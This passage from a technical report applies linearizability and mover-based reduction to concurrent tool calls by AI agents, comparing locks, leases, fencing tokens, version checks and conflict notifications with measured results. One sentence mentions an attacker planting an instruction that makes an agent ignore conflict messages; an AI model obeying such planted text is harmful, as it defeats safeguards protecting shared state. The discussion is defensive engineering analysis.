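3. A adds x to q.
4. B adds y to p.
5. A removes an item from p and gets y.
6. B removes an item from q and gets x.

We can explain the results for queue p alone by placing B's addition before A's, and for queue q alone by placing A's addition before B's. But A adds to p before q, and B adds to q before p, so the two explanations can't both hold. They would require step 4 to come before step 1, step 1 before step 3, step 3 before step 2, and step 2 before step 4.

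Locality lets us combine linearizable objects, but it doesn't make a sequence of operations on them atomic. If an agent reads an account balance with one linearizable tool and pays with another, someone else can still spend the money between the two linearization points.

The right condition for a sequence of tool calls is serializability, which requires whole transactions to have the same outcome as if they had run one after another. Strict serializability also preserves the real-time order of transactions that don't overlap. Herlihy and Wing describe linearizability as the special case of strict serializability in which each transaction is one operation on one object. Neither form of serializability is local, so we can't establish either one by checking tools one at a time.

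Serializability can also force agents to abandon work. In another of Herlihy and Wing's examples, A reads x and B reads y, and both get 0. B then tries to write 1 to x, while A tries to write 1 to y. If both writes succeed, each has to come before the other, because each read the value that the other overwrote. One of them therefore has to start again, which for an agent may mean discarding minutes of inference. If the specification defines a result for an operation in every state, linearizability alone never requires that operation to wait for another.

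### The canary that matches no serial order

*CoAgent* gives a measured example from a Kubernetes cluster in which every tool call worked correctly but the result was wrong. A faulty update had left three services running a bad software image, and agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy that later receives a small share of the live traffic, for one of these services, called geo. The canary had to use the same image as geo.

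| Time | Agent | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | A | Lists the services | Finds three with the bad image |
| 4.5 s | B | Reads geo's image | Gets the bad image |
| 6.1 s | B | Creates the canary with that image | The canary has the bad image |
| 8.2 s | A | Repairs the three services | The canary still has the bad image |

Both agents reported success. A's final check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside the task. No alarm went off because the canary wasn't running any copies yet, so the error would have stayed hidden until the next release sent traffic to the canary.

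No serial order produces this outcome, because the canary would have ended up with the good image in either order. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found the canary and repaired it along with the other three services.

We can locate the problem by looking for each agent's linearization point. B's two steps could have happened together at any instant from 4.5 to 6.1 seconds, because geo's image didn't change. A has no such instant, because B would have read the good image if A had taken effect first, and A's list would have included the canary if B had taken effect first. Neither order produces the observed results, even if we ignore the real-time order.

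The agents also never wrote to the same service. A repaired existing services and B created a new one, so giving each agent its own services to edit wouldn't have prevented the error. *CoAgent* argues that a more capable model would have acted the same way, because each action was correct given the state of the cluster at that moment.

### How linearizability compares with reduction

In *Proving Linearizability Using Reduction*, Wen, Song and You (2018) prove that every history in which all operations finish is linearizable if two conditions hold. First, every path through every operation must contain a stretch that fits the mover pattern and does what the specification requires. Second, the remaining steps must not change the operation's input or affect anything the specification describes. The commit step of the stretch can then serve as the linearization point.

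This lets us ignore some steps that would otherwise break the pattern. For example, a budget agent might update a shared "last active" time before it reads the balance. Other agents can see that update, so it may be a non-mover. If the specification covers only payments and the balance, and the "last active" time doesn't affect either, even indirectly, we can leave the update out when we check the pattern.

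Wen and colleagues also treat a read as a right mover if a later write succeeds only when the value hasn't changed since the read. They assume the program can detect a value that changes and then changes back, for example with a version number. If the budget agent's last step worked this way, a successful call would consist of a right mover, two both-movers and a non-mover, which fits the pattern.

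An operation can be linearizable without fitting the mover pattern. In Herlihy and Wing's queue, a process adds an item in two shared steps, first reserving the next numbered slot and later storing the item there. To remove an item, a process checks the slots in order and takes the first item it finds. Both steps of the addition are non-movers, because the order of reservations determines which process gets which slot, and the order of storing and checking determines whether a remover finds the item.

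Suppose A has reserved slot 1 but not yet stored x, and B reserves slot 2, stores y and finishes. If C removes an item now, it finds slot 1 empty and takes y, so B's addition came first. If A stores x before C looks, C takes x, so A's addition came first. Both outcomes are acceptable because the two additions overlap. But their order is still undecided when B finishes, so we can't pick one line of the code as the linearization point.

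Agents could use the same design for a folder of numbered task files. An agent would reserve a number, have its model write the task from private instructions, and save the file under that number. The call fails Lipton's test because inference lies between two non-movers. But it is still linearizable however long the model takes, provided the agents that collect tasks follow the design's rules for removing items.

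Reduction is easier to apply when it works, because we can compare steps two at a time and don't need a separate specification of what the call should do. Linearizability covers more designs, but we have to write that specification and consider whole histories. It also lets us show that a call is not atomic by finding one history with no valid order.

### Checking recorded histories

To check a real system, developers can record when each call starts and ends, what it received and what it returned. A program then searches for a valid sequential order. Lowe's slides on testing for linearizability describe Wing and Gong's 1993 algorithm for this search. The algorithm runs the operations on a simple sequential version of the object, trying every order that the real-time order allows and undoing operations when it backtracks. If an order reproduces all the recorded results, the history is linearizable.

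Lowe's *Testing for Linearizability* describes a way to test by generating many random histories and checking whether each one is linearizable. It compares five algorithms for the check, four of them new. Such testing can reveal errors but can't prove that none exist.

The difficulty is the number of possible orders. Ten calls that all overlap can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Enea (2022), in *Checking Linearizability*, cites a 1997 result that checking even a single history is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Efficient Linearizability Monitoring* (2025) notes that checkers for arbitrary objects need exponential time, which makes them impractical for histories with thousands of events.

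Agents make relatively few calls, and the structure of the problem can reduce the number of cases to check. In the budget example, the balance after a set of payments doesn't depend on their order, so a checker only has to remember which sets of calls it has already tried. Ten calls have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets. If two agents make 100 calls each, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to interleave them. But because each agent's calls have a fixed order, the checker only needs to track how many calls from each agent it has placed, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations.

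The scaffold has to log the start of a call before it reads the files. If it logs the start only when it sends the request, the recorded call is too short, and the checker may report a violation that never happened because it doesn't try instants before the recorded start. If the recorded call is too long, the checker allows extra orders and may miss a real violation. Clock differences between machines can cause both errors.

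Checking every possible history of a program is much harder than checking one recorded history. Enea's slides give the results for programs with finitely many states. With a fixed limit on the number of threads, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the program. *Verifying Concurrent Programs Against Sequential Specifications* (Bouajjani, Emmi and colleagues, 2013) proves that no algorithm can solve the problem in general when the number of threads is unlimited. This case becomes solvable, though EXPSPACE-complete, if the linearization points are fixed in advance. A scaffold is therefore easier to verify if its developers can name the step at which each call takes effect.

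## Repairing a call that fails the checks

The budget call fails the checks because it reads the shared balance, waits for the model and then writes the balance, and neither the read nor the write can move past another agent's steps. To repair it, we can keep other agents from accessing the balance between the read and the write, check at the write that no other agent has changed it since the read, or promise less about what the read returns.

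### Holding a lock from read to write

Suppose every process that uses the balance must first take the same lock, and the scaffold keeps the lock until it has finished.

| Step | Class |
|---|---|
| Take the lock | Right mover |
| Read the balance into b | Both-mover |
| Get m from the model | Both-mover |
| Compare m with b | Both-mover |
| Pay m and write b − m | Both-mover |
| Release the lock | Left mover |

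The sequence now fits the mover pattern, so the short proof from the atomic version applies. If two agents both want to spend 60, one waits until the other has finished, then reads a balance of 40 and does not spend.

The drawback is that calls using the balance must wait for one another. If each call takes a minute, at most 60 an hour can use the balance, however many agents are running.

Locks can also cause deadlocks. Many systems offer a shared lock, which several readers can hold at once, and an exclusive lock for writing. If both budget agents take a shared lock to read the balance, neither can write until the other releases its lock. Taking the exclusive lock before reading avoids this, but an agent that is still exploring doesn't know what it will need to write.

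In *CoAgent*'s canary task, agent A repairs services while agent B copies the software image of one of them. Both agents began by reading widely, which gave them many shared locks. After about 16 seconds, neither could continue. B couldn't create its canary because A had locked the list of services, and A couldn't repair the service because B had locked its image. The system aborted B, which spent about 21 seconds suspended and then redid all its work. The run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents ran one after the other.

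Aborting an agent also means undoing what it has already written. The locks hide those writes from other agents, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### When the lock expires during inference

If a scaffold crashes while holding a lock, any other program that needs the lock waits forever. Most systems therefore use a lease, which is a lock that expires. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) recommends an expiry time for this reason, but shows that it creates another problem. A program may pause for longer than the lease, for example while its language runtime reclaims memory, then resume as if it still held the lease and overwrite another program's work.

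Such a pause is an accident in an ordinary program, but an agent may pause for a minute during normal inference. The table shows two budget agents with a lease of 30 seconds.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Recorded balance | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Takes the lock, reads 100 | | 100 | 0 |
| 30 s | Lease expires during inference | | 100 | 0 |
| 31 s | | Takes the lock, reads 100 | 100 | 0 |
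| 40 s | Model returns 60, pays, writes 40 | | 40 | 60 |
| 50 s | | Model returns 60, pays, writes 40 | 40 | 120 |

Once the lease has expired, B can use the balance between A's read and A's write, so both of those steps are non-movers again.

*Token Coherence* (2026), which describes a system for sharing documents among agents, uses a default lease of 30 seconds. If the new version hasn't arrived by then, the server restores the last committed version and the agent has to start again. This keeps the data consistent, but it can throw away a valid change because the model was slow. The paper calls this an unforeseen sensitivity and doesn't offer a formula for choosing the lease, because that would require knowing how model response times vary.

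A longer lease helps, but it also makes everyone else wait longer after a crash. With Anthropic's default limit of 10 minutes and two retries, one call can last half an hour, and a lease that covers it would have to last as long. The scaffold can instead take a short lease and renew it while the model is working. *LeaseGuard* (2026), which tests a broker that controls access for privileged agents, found that the broker still let a newcomer displace a working agent whose lease had run out. It concludes that the broker needs either reliable renewals or a way to check whether the holder is still alive.

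Even lease renewals can get lost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that an expired lease permits the system to reassign the work but doesn't show that the old worker has stopped. A request that the worker sent before the expiry may also arrive afterwards, so the server that receives the write has to check it.

A shared service can use fencing tokens to reject writes from a client that has lost its lock. These tokens are numbers that increase each time a client takes the lock. In an example from Hazelcast, which makes distributed data software, one client takes the lock and receives the number 1. It then pauses and loses the lock to another client, which receives the number 2 and passes it to the shared service. When the first client resumes and sends a write with the number 1, the service rejects it.

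In the budget example, the reads have to carry tokens too. Suppose A holds token 1 and B holds token 2. If B sends its token when it reads the balance at 31 seconds, the ledger will reject A's write at 40 seconds. If only the writes carry tokens, the ledger hasn't received token 2 by then, so it accepts A's write and later B's, and the agents still pay 120.

None of these sources explains fencing in terms of movers, but the argument follows from the definition. If the ledger accepts A's write, nobody with a higher token has used the balance yet. Nobody with a lower token can have used it since A's read either, because that read showed the ledger token 1. A's read can therefore move right until it is next to the write. This holds even if the lease expired long ago, so the design's safety depends on the tokens, and the lease only reduces wasted work.

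A bank that makes the payments won't know about these tokens. If A sends the payment before the ledger rejects its write, the money is gone. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) stresses that expiry does not undo an action already on its way, and that a new token does not show that the old action failed.

A safer scaffold first reserves the money in the ledger, then pays with an idempotency key so it can retry. The reservation is the commit step. The balance, the reserved amounts and the payments always add up to 100, so the agents can't overspend while the bank is processing a payment. If A disappears, its 60 stays reserved until someone finds out whether the bank paid. If the bank declines, returning the money to the balance is a separate operation with its own commit step.

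### Checking the version at the write

The scaffold can also run the model without a lock and look for changes afterwards. Database engineers call this optimistic concurrency control. The ledger stores a version number that rises with every change, and the call has four steps:

1. Read the balance b and its version v together.
2. Get m from the model.
3. Compare m with b.
4. In one atomic step, check that the version is still v. If it is, pay m, write b − m and raise the version. Otherwise, change nothing and start again.

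| Order | Agent A | Agent B | Recorded balance | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 100, version 7 | | 100 | 7 |
| 2 | | Reads 100, version 7 | 100 | 7 |
| 3 | Model returns 60 | | 100 | 7 |
| 4 | | Model returns 60 | 100 | 7 |
| 5 | Finds version 7, pays 60 | | 40 | 8 |
| 6 | | Finds version 8, pays nothing | 40 | 8 |
| 7 | | Starts again, reads 40, version 8 | 40 | 8 |

The read before a successful check is a right mover under Wen and colleagues' rule, because nobody has changed the balance between the read and the check. A successful call therefore fits the mover pattern.

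*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures the two mistakes that make this check unreliable. It tests ways of guarding 16 infrastructure operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job or granting a role.

One mistake is to check first and write in a separate step. In tests that forced another process's change into the gap between the two, 45.5% of decisions led to unsafe writes, the same rate as with no check. When the changes came at random times, they rarely fell into such a short gap and the rate never exceeded 0.2%, so ordinary testing could easily miss the error.

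The other mistake is to let the model supply the version number. Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different version from the one it was shown in 43.7% of its proposals. If another process's change happens to raise the version to the number the model wrote, the check passes and the outdated action goes ahead. This made 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's decisions unsafe, and 4.9% across the three models in the main test. There were no unsafe writes when the software used the version it had recorded itself. A proof that allows arbitrary replies would have revealed the flaw, because an adversary can always choose the matching number.

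If a call reads ten files and its action depends on all of them, the last step has to check all ten versions and write in a single atomic step. A database can do this in one transaction. It is much harder if the files, the calendar and the payment service are separate systems.

### What a failed attempt may leave behind

Agent B's failed attempt in the table still contains a read that can't move past A's write. To show that the whole call is atomic, we have to remove that attempt from the run.

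Flanagan, Freund and Qadeer justify this step in *Exploiting Purity for Atomicity* (2005). They call a block of code pure if it leaves the program's state unchanged whenever it ends normally. Their example is a loop that keeps trying to take a lock. A failed attempt changes nothing, so they delete it from the run and apply Lipton's method to the successful attempt. If a budget call fails three times and then succeeds, we can likewise delete the first three attempts.

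This works only if a failed attempt has sent no messages, written no files and made no payments. Many agents can't meet that condition. *CoAgent* points out that a change to a live Kubernetes cluster takes effect at once, and that an agent has to see the effect before it can continue debugging. Version checks therefore suit calls that gather information, think and then act only once, at the end.

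Every failed attempt uses up tokens and quota. Flanagan and colleagues handle such side effects by classing variables like performance counters as unstable. They let every read or write of an unstable variable involve an arbitrary value, so these accesses can move in both directions. An API quota can be treated this way if the proof already allows the provider to refuse any request.

The failed draft may remain in the agent's context. This is harmless if the proof allows arbitrary replies, because the model could give the same replies with or without the draft.

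How the model responds still affects how much work a repair takes. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often the models tried them again.

| What the model received after the block | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| A message that the version had changed, and a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The same message with the current data | 26.6% |
| A message that a precondition had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
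| The same message, naming the condition that failed | 1.6% |

A clear message saves retries, but the guard has to stay in place in every case.

An agent's attempt to update the budget fails only if another agent has changed the balance, so some agent always makes progress. But a slow agent's check may never succeed, for example if its model takes a minute and other agents change the balance every ten seconds. Such an agent could take a lock after several failures.

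### Promising less about the read

We can also turn a non-mover into a mover by describing it less precisely. *A Calculus of Atomic Actions* (Elmas, Qadeer and Tasiran, 2009) presents a method that alternates between weakening the descriptions of steps and combining steps into larger atomic blocks. A weaker description must allow everything the real step can do, and may allow more, so any safety property that holds under the weaker description also holds for the real program.

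Civl's *Mover Types* gives an example with a counter that other threads can only increase. An exact read of the counter is a non-mover. A weaker read, which may return any number at least as large as the counter's current value, is a left mover because any number it could return after an increase could also have been returned before it.

We could specify that the budget read returns any balance the account has had so far. The list of past balances only grows, so the read can return anything after another agent's write that it could have returned before it. The read is therefore a right mover, by the same inclusion that determines when inference can move.

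With this description, the call fits the pattern without a lock or a version check. The resulting atomic step chooses any past balance b, gets an amount m that is at most b, pays m and writes b − m. Two of these steps in a row can both choose 100, and the agents can pay 120 in total. The reduction is correct, but the simplified program overspends just as the real one does.

To prove the spending limit, we have to change the write so that it subtracts m from the current balance if the balance is at least m, and otherwise does nothing. The balance then never becomes negative, whatever value of b the model was given. The read is still a right mover and the conditional subtraction is the only non-mover, so the call is atomic and the original proof works again.

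The weaker promise does give up other properties:

- We can't prove that an agent never spends more than half the current balance if the scaffold checks that rule against b. The rule would have to be part of the final step.
- We can't prove that a refusal was necessary. If the scaffold refuses because m is more than b, a deposit may have covered the payment in the meantime.
- We can't prove that reports come in a sensible order. An agent could report a balance of 40 and later report 100, even if nobody deposited anything.

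Flanagan and colleagues give an example of the same loss in a program that searches for a free disk block one block at a time. Another process may free a block that the search has passed and then take one that it hasn't reached. The search can therefore fail even though at least one block was always free. The researchers can prove that the program either allocates a free block or reports failure, but not that a failure means the disk was full. An agent that checks a list of meeting rooms one at a time has the same limitation.

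### How the snapshot proof regains an exact answer

Gangamreddypalli and colleagues prove an exact result using weaker reads. Their program takes a snapshot by reading every cell of a memory twice and starting over if the two readings differ. Each cell has a timestamp that rises by 1 with every write.

The exact reads are non-movers because other processes may write at any time. The researchers replace them with weaker ones.

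| Reading | What the weaker read may return | Class |
|---|---|---|
| First | The current contents, or anything with an older timestamp | Right mover |
| Second | The current contents, or anything with a newer timestamp | Left mover |

Suppose a write raises a cell's timestamp from 7 to 8. If the first reading returned 7 just before the write, it could also have returned 7 after it, because the first reading may return a timestamp older than the current one. If the second reading returned 8 just after the write, it could also have returned 8 before it, because the second reading may return a newer one.

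An attempt now consists of right movers, then left movers, then a comparison of private data, so it can be treated as one atomic step. Let t be a cell's timestamp when that step occurs. The first reading returns a timestamp of at most t, and the second returns one of at least t. If the timestamps match, both equal t, and a reading that returns timestamp t must also return the cell's real contents. A successful attempt therefore returns what was in memory at that step. A failed attempt has no effect, so we can ignore it.

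No single line of the program is always the linearization point, and Gangamreddypalli and colleagues cite a result that a proof without reduction would need prophecy variables, which hold guesses about later events. This proof avoids that difficulty, but their method requires someone to invent suitable weaker reads, which they say takes creativity.

A scaffold that reads a project's files in this way could postpone the second reading until after inference. Inference is a both-mover, so it can come between the right movers and the left movers. If the agent only answers a question privately, a match between the two readings would show that the files it used were still current when the model finished. If the agent edits the files, the second reading and the edit would have to be one step, as in the version check.

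### When acting on a stale read is safe

A version check fails after any change, including a harmless one. If someone deposits 50 while a budget agent is waiting for its model, the agent has to start again, even though the deposit made the payment safer. The conditional subtraction would let the payment through.

Zheng and colleagues measured this difference with pairs of changes. In one pair, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. The harmless change is an audit entry that another process adds to the record, which raises the version but doesn't affect the decision. In the other change, the validation fails. The table covers 3,520 scripted decisions for each guard, including 1,600 with a harmless change.

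| What the guard checks | Harmless changes that block the action | Actions completed safely, out of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Whether the record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Whether the action's conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

No guard allowed an unsafe write in these tests. A stale read is therefore not unsafe in itself, but the study can't show how often stale reads are harmless in practice, because the researchers chose the mix of changes.

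Khan tested how often a newer value would change an agent's decision. In a controlled task where agents assigned priorities to tickets, it changed the decision in 150 of 200 cases. In recorded sessions, the rate depended on the agent's job. A newer value changed all 43 decisions by an agent that reviewed a document, 18 of 33 by an engineer agent that also had other information, and none of 100 by an editor agent that wrote a definition without relying on the old text.

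Checking only the conditions is risky if the list of conditions is incomplete. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that weren't on their list, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The guard that checked conditions missed all five. The version check stopped three, but missed a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete and a quota that had run out, because both changes were in other tables.

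Making the delete command search for references worked if the new reference was already in place when the command started, but failed in all 100 trials in which the deletion overlapped with adding the reference. The researchers stopped these errors by making both operations lock the file's record before looking for references. The lock lasted only for the final check and the deletion, and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. Holding the lock from read to write would cause long waits because it would also cover inference.

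### What locks and version checks cost

*CoAgent* compares these methods on ten pairs of tasks, all chosen so that the two agents would conflict. Five pairs run in simulated office software and five on a live Kubernetes cluster. The researchers ran each pair ten times with each method, using deepseek-v4-flash.

| Method | Speed compared with serial | Tokens compared with serial | Interruptions or errors |
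|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | Only 13% of trials correct |
| Locks | 1.04 times | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Version checks | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 aborts per trial |

Locking removed almost all the benefit of running two agents at once, and version checks were slower than running them one after the other. In the canary task, agent B began by listing all the services, so each of agent A's three repairs counted as a conflict. B threw away about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

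Khan's results look much better. Khan ran 900 sessions with GPT-4o and 900 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, divided equally among three workloads and three methods. The table shows how often agents acted on outdated reads in the GPT-4o sessions.

| Workload | No protection | Locks | Version checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor and a reviewer share a document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A planner writes a plan and an executor follows it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
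| Three agents pass a support ticket along | 33% | 0% | 3% |

The remaining 3% occurred because the software skipped the version check for agents that wrote nothing. One agent read an old ticket and passed its decision to the next agent, which acted on it. An agent that only reads therefore also needs a check if others rely on its answer.

Version checks added no measurable cost in most comparisons. In a more sensitive test on the planning workload, with 5% of commits made to fail at random, they used about 8% more tokens. Locks clearly raised costs only on the ticket workload, where a session went from 0.32 to 0.52 cents with GPT-4o and from 1.24 to 2.77 cents with Claude. Khan summarizes the cost with locks as at most 1.6 and 2.3 times the unprotected cost.

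Several differences between the studies explain the contrast:

- **Lost work:** Khan's software can drop a conflicting operation. In the editing workload, both methods dropped the reviewer's change in every session. *CoAgent* counts a trial as correct only if the final state matches a serial run of both tasks, so an aborted agent has to do its work again.
- **Length of the work:** Khan's planning sessions used only about 1,100 tokens, and a failed check repeats one generation. *CoAgent* restarts the agent's whole task.
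- **Amount of conflict:** *CoAgent* tested only pairs that conflict, while Khan's planning workload has almost no conflicts.
- **Baseline:** Khan compares with unprotected agents that run at the same time, and *CoAgent* with agents that take turns. Measured against its own uncoordinated agents, *CoAgent*'s locks would make a run about 1.4 times as long and its version checks about 1.6 times.

Khan also ran 155 pairs of sessions with GPT-4o-mini under far more conflict, with up to 16 agents sharing one item. Each abort added roughly one repeated generation, so the extra tokens rose in proportion to the number of aborts. An abort rate of 14% added about 15% to the tokens, and a rate near 90% almost doubled them. *CoAgent*'s figure of 1.83 times is consistent with this, although it counts aborts per pair of tasks. Developers can therefore reduce the extra tokens by checking after each model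 call, where the scaffold can commit safely, instead of once at the end of a long task.

Khan's computer-checked proofs show that locks, and version checks that cover every operation, prevent agents from committing on outdated values, whatever the model returns.

### Telling the model about the conflict

*CoAgent* proposes avoiding both the waiting and the repeated work by having the software notify an agent when a value it has read changes. The model then decides whether its plan needs repair.

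The software assigns the agents a serial order before they start, and tries to produce the same result as running them one at a time in that order. Suppose A comes before B.

1. When B reads something, it gets the value that includes A's changes so far. When A reads, it doesn't see B's changes.
2. Writes take effect immediately. If A writes something after B has already written it, the software can undo B's write, apply A's, and then put B's back.
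3. If A changes something that B has already read, B receives a message with the new value before its next inference. B can keep its plan, change part of it or withdraw it.

Messages go only from earlier agents to later ones. Otherwise two agents could keep invalidating each other's results forever, for example if one sets x to half of y and the other sets y to half of x.

When A repaired the service in the canary task, B received a message, reread the image and corrected one field of its canary. This took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds for starting again after a failed version check. The whole run took 32.8 seconds. Over the ten pairs of tasks, the method was 1.4 times as fast as serial execution and used 1.15 times as many tokens.

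Payments and emails are an exception because the software can't undo them. B has to wait until A has finished its whole task before making a payment, but it can do the rest of its work in the meantime.

*CoAgent* sketches a proof that the outcome is serializable, under three assumptions. The first is that each agent would succeed if it ran alone. The second is that agents act only through tools that correctly declare what they read and write, and that they process each message before acting again. The third is that an agent that receives a message correctly judges whether the change matters and repairs exactly the actions that depended on it.

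The scaffold can enforce much of the second assumption, but the last one depends on the model's judgement. A model that can return any value can wrongly reply that nothing needs to change, so the proof doesn't cover an arbitrary model. Suppose budget agent B plans to pay 60 and learns that A has reduced the balance to 40. If B's model replies that the plan is still fine, and no other check stops the payment, the agents pay 120 in total.

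In 5 of 100 trials, the agent received the message but misjudged whether it mattered. *CoAgent* predicts that stronger models will do better, and they may well, but a lower error rate doesn't guarantee that the agent will judge every message correctly. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who plants an instruction to ignore the messages.

Without the assumption about judgement, the software can still put the writes in the right order, because it does this without calling the model. But it can't ensure that the written values are right, since an agent may have computed them from outdated data.

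For the budget, developers could combine the messages with the conditional subtraction. The ledger would enforce the limit regardless of the model's output, and the messages would help agents avoid wasted work. If B ignored the message and tried to pay 60 from a balance of 40, the ledger would reject the payment. B would then need another model call, but the budget would not be overdrawn.

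## Orchestration patterns that pass and patterns that fail

Orchestration is how a scaffold arranges its model calls, such as in sequence, in parallel or nested. According to *CoAgent*, current multi-agent systems run one agent at a time, divide the shared state so that no two agents write to the same part, or give each agent its own copy of the state and merge the copies at the end. The table below shows whether these patterns and several others pass. A pattern passes if we can treat the call, or group of calls, as one atomic step.

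No published work appears to classify these patterns by mover type. This report's verdicts come from applying Lipton's theorem and its extension by Gangamreddypalli and colleagues. They assume that the model may return any permitted value. R, L, B and N stand for right mover, left mover, both-mover and non-mover.

| Pattern | Movers | Verdict | Condition behind the verdict | Smallest change that reverses it |
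|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent in a loop, no other writer | B, with N for a write that others can see | Passes | At most one visible write per call | Someone else edits a file that the agent reads and rewrites |
| Parallel calls over frozen inputs, joined in a fixed order | B in every branch | Passes | Every call ends | The branches read live files |
| Append-only log | B, B, N | Passes | The entry doesn't depend on what is missing from the log | The agent appends only if nobody else has |
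| Shared scratchpad | N, B, N | Fails | Other agents write to it during the call | The software appends each contribution |
| Private copies merged at the end | N, B, N | Fails | Other agents change what the agent read | The merge rejects work based on changed data |
| Several tool calls run in parallel | N beside N | Fails | The order of their effects matters | The tools use only private or frozen data |
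| Acting on a partial stream | N, B, N | Fails | More shared actions may follow | The scaffold waits for the whole reply |
| Acting on a speculative branch | N in every branch | Fails | Losing branches change shared state | The scaffold acts only after choosing a branch |
| Sub-agent as a tool | Depends on its steps | Passes if its work is private | It exchanges no messages with others | It reads and rewrites shared state |
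| User messages during a call | R, B, N | Passes if the scaffold queues them | The call takes no message after it acts | The scaffold adds a message between two actions |
| A whole loop of calls | N, B, N, N, B, N | Fails | Others use the same state between calls | The agent publishes once, with a version check |

### One agent with no other writer

If an agent is the only writer in a folder, all its reads are both-movers. If nobody else reads the folder either, its writes are both-movers too, and the whole loop is atomic however many calls it contains.

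When other people can look at the folder, each write they can see is a non-mover. A call that edits one file still passes, but a call that renames a function in one file and then updates another file to match fails, because a colleague might run the program between the two edits.

"No other writer" has to rule out people and background programs too. If a developer corrects a typo in a file while the model is rewriting it, the scaffold will erase the correction when it saves the model's version.

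### Parallel calls over frozen inputs

Suppose three reviewers, A, B and C, examine the same commit, which is an unchanging snapshot of a project. Each reviewer reads the files, calls the model and returns a private comment. The scaffold waits for all three and joins the comments in the order A, B, C.

Lipton's theorem is about steps in a sequence, so we first have to remove the parallelism. Gangamreddypalli and colleagues prove a rule for this. Let s₁ and s₂ be pieces of code that run in parallel, where neither uses local variables that the other changes. We can replace them with s₁ followed by s₂ if at least one of these conditions holds:

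- s₁ is a left mover, and it always terminates when it runs alone.
- s₂ is a right mover, and it can't fail.

Either condition lets us move all of s₁ before all of s₂. "Fail" here means violating an assertion, the kind of error the proof should rule out. An API error that the scaffold handles is an ordinary result.

The paper gives an example of why the condition on failure is necessary. A variable x starts at 0. One branch adds 1 to it, while the other asserts that x is greater than 0 and then reads some number no larger than x. That read is a right mover. In the parallel program, the second branch can run first, and the assertion fails. If we replaced the program with "add, then read", the assertion would always hold, so we would have proved a faulty program correct.

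The condition on termination prevents a similar mistake. If s₁ ran forever, the sequential program would never reach s₂, and the proof would not cover any failure in s₂. We only have to show that s₁ terminates when no other process interferes. For a model call, a time limit and a maximum number of retries are enough, provided the scaffold's own code also terminates.

The reviewers' steps are all both-movers, so they satisfy either condition. Applying the rule twice gives A, then B, then C, and Lipton's theorem lets us treat that sequence as one atomic step. Developers who use Civl for this must check termination and failure themselves, because its extended version doesn't. The researchers checked both by hand in their case studies, which include protocols for replicated storage and for keeping processor caches consistent.

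If the reviewers read live files instead of a commit, the group contains at least three non-movers, and A and C may comment on different versions. The order of the results also matters. Restate gives examples that start several checks of an insurance claim at once but always return the results in the same order. If each branch instead added its result to a list when it finished, the list's order would depend on timing, and the proof would have to cover every possible order.

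### Append-only logs

An agent that writes a log entry from private information performs two both-movers and then an append. The append is a non-mover, like adding lines to a shared file, but the mover pattern allows one non-mover.

Most agents read the log before they write, and an exact read is another non-mover. If the proof lets the read return any earlier state of the log, the read becomes a right mover, like the weakened budget read, and the call passes.

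However, a weaker read can't prove that an entry is missing. Suppose agents claim tasks by writing "I'll take task 7" if the log contains no earlier claim. Two agents may read the log before either writes, and then both do the task. To prevent this, the software that keeps the log must check for an earlier claim and add the new one in a single step.

The append also has to add text without overwriting what other agents have written. Letta, an agent platform, lets several agents share a block of text. Khan asked four agents at the same time to read a shared plan in such a block and append their next step. Over six rounds, later writes replaced 18 of the 24 additions, leaving an average of one per round.

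### Shared scratchpads

An agent that reads a scratchpad, calls the model and writes a new version follows the same sequence as the budget agent. The read before inference and the write after it are both non-movers. When Khan had four agents write to one shared item at the same time, they silently overwrote each other's writes in all 20 trials.

Overwriting is a concurrency error when the new text was supposed to build on the old. If the agents write without reading first, each call has only one shared access and passes the test. Overwriting isn't a concurrency error in that case, because one agent's text would replace another's even if they took turns.

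LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, keeps shared state under named keys. By default, a new value overwrites the existing one, but developers can attach a reducer function to a key to combine the two. *Seeking help with some merge message issues*, a thread on the forum of LangGraph's developer, LangChain, explains that a reducer determines how values combine, while a join determines when the next step can start.

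Khan tested keys without reducers. If two parallel steps write to the same key in one round, LangGraph stops with an error. If a later step writes to the key, the new value replaces the old one without warning. Khan found the error message in issues or pull requests from 34 outside projects. Nobody can count the silent overwrites this way because they produce no message.

One silent failure occurred in deer-flow, the ByteDance application mentioned earlier. According to an issue filed in May 2026, the agent's to-do list was visible during a run but vanished at the end. The project's regression test showed that a later step caused this by setting the list to an empty value. In an April copy of the documentation, *thread state*, the to-do list has no reducer, although the list of output files does. Khan reproduced the bug with two to-do items, which disappeared without a reducer and survived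 with the one deer-flow's developers had written.

That repair conflicts with a LangChain component that declares the same key with a different type, and removing the reducer brings back the original bug. Both issues were still open in June 2026.

Khan calls the deer-flow bug a silent lost update, but it differs from the error in the budget example. The faulty step ran after the list was complete, so it would have erased the list even if every step had been atomic. A proof that treats the steps as atomic could still reveal this bug if it describes the update correctly.

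A reducer that appends turns the scratchpad into an append-only log. Khan proved that such a reducer keeps every contribution in a simplified model of LangGraph's state. Letta's documentation suggests giving each agent its own section instead. Each agent is then the only writer of its section, so reading that section is a both-mover and only the write is a non-mover. Reading the other agents' sections adds more non-movers.

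### Private copies merged at the end
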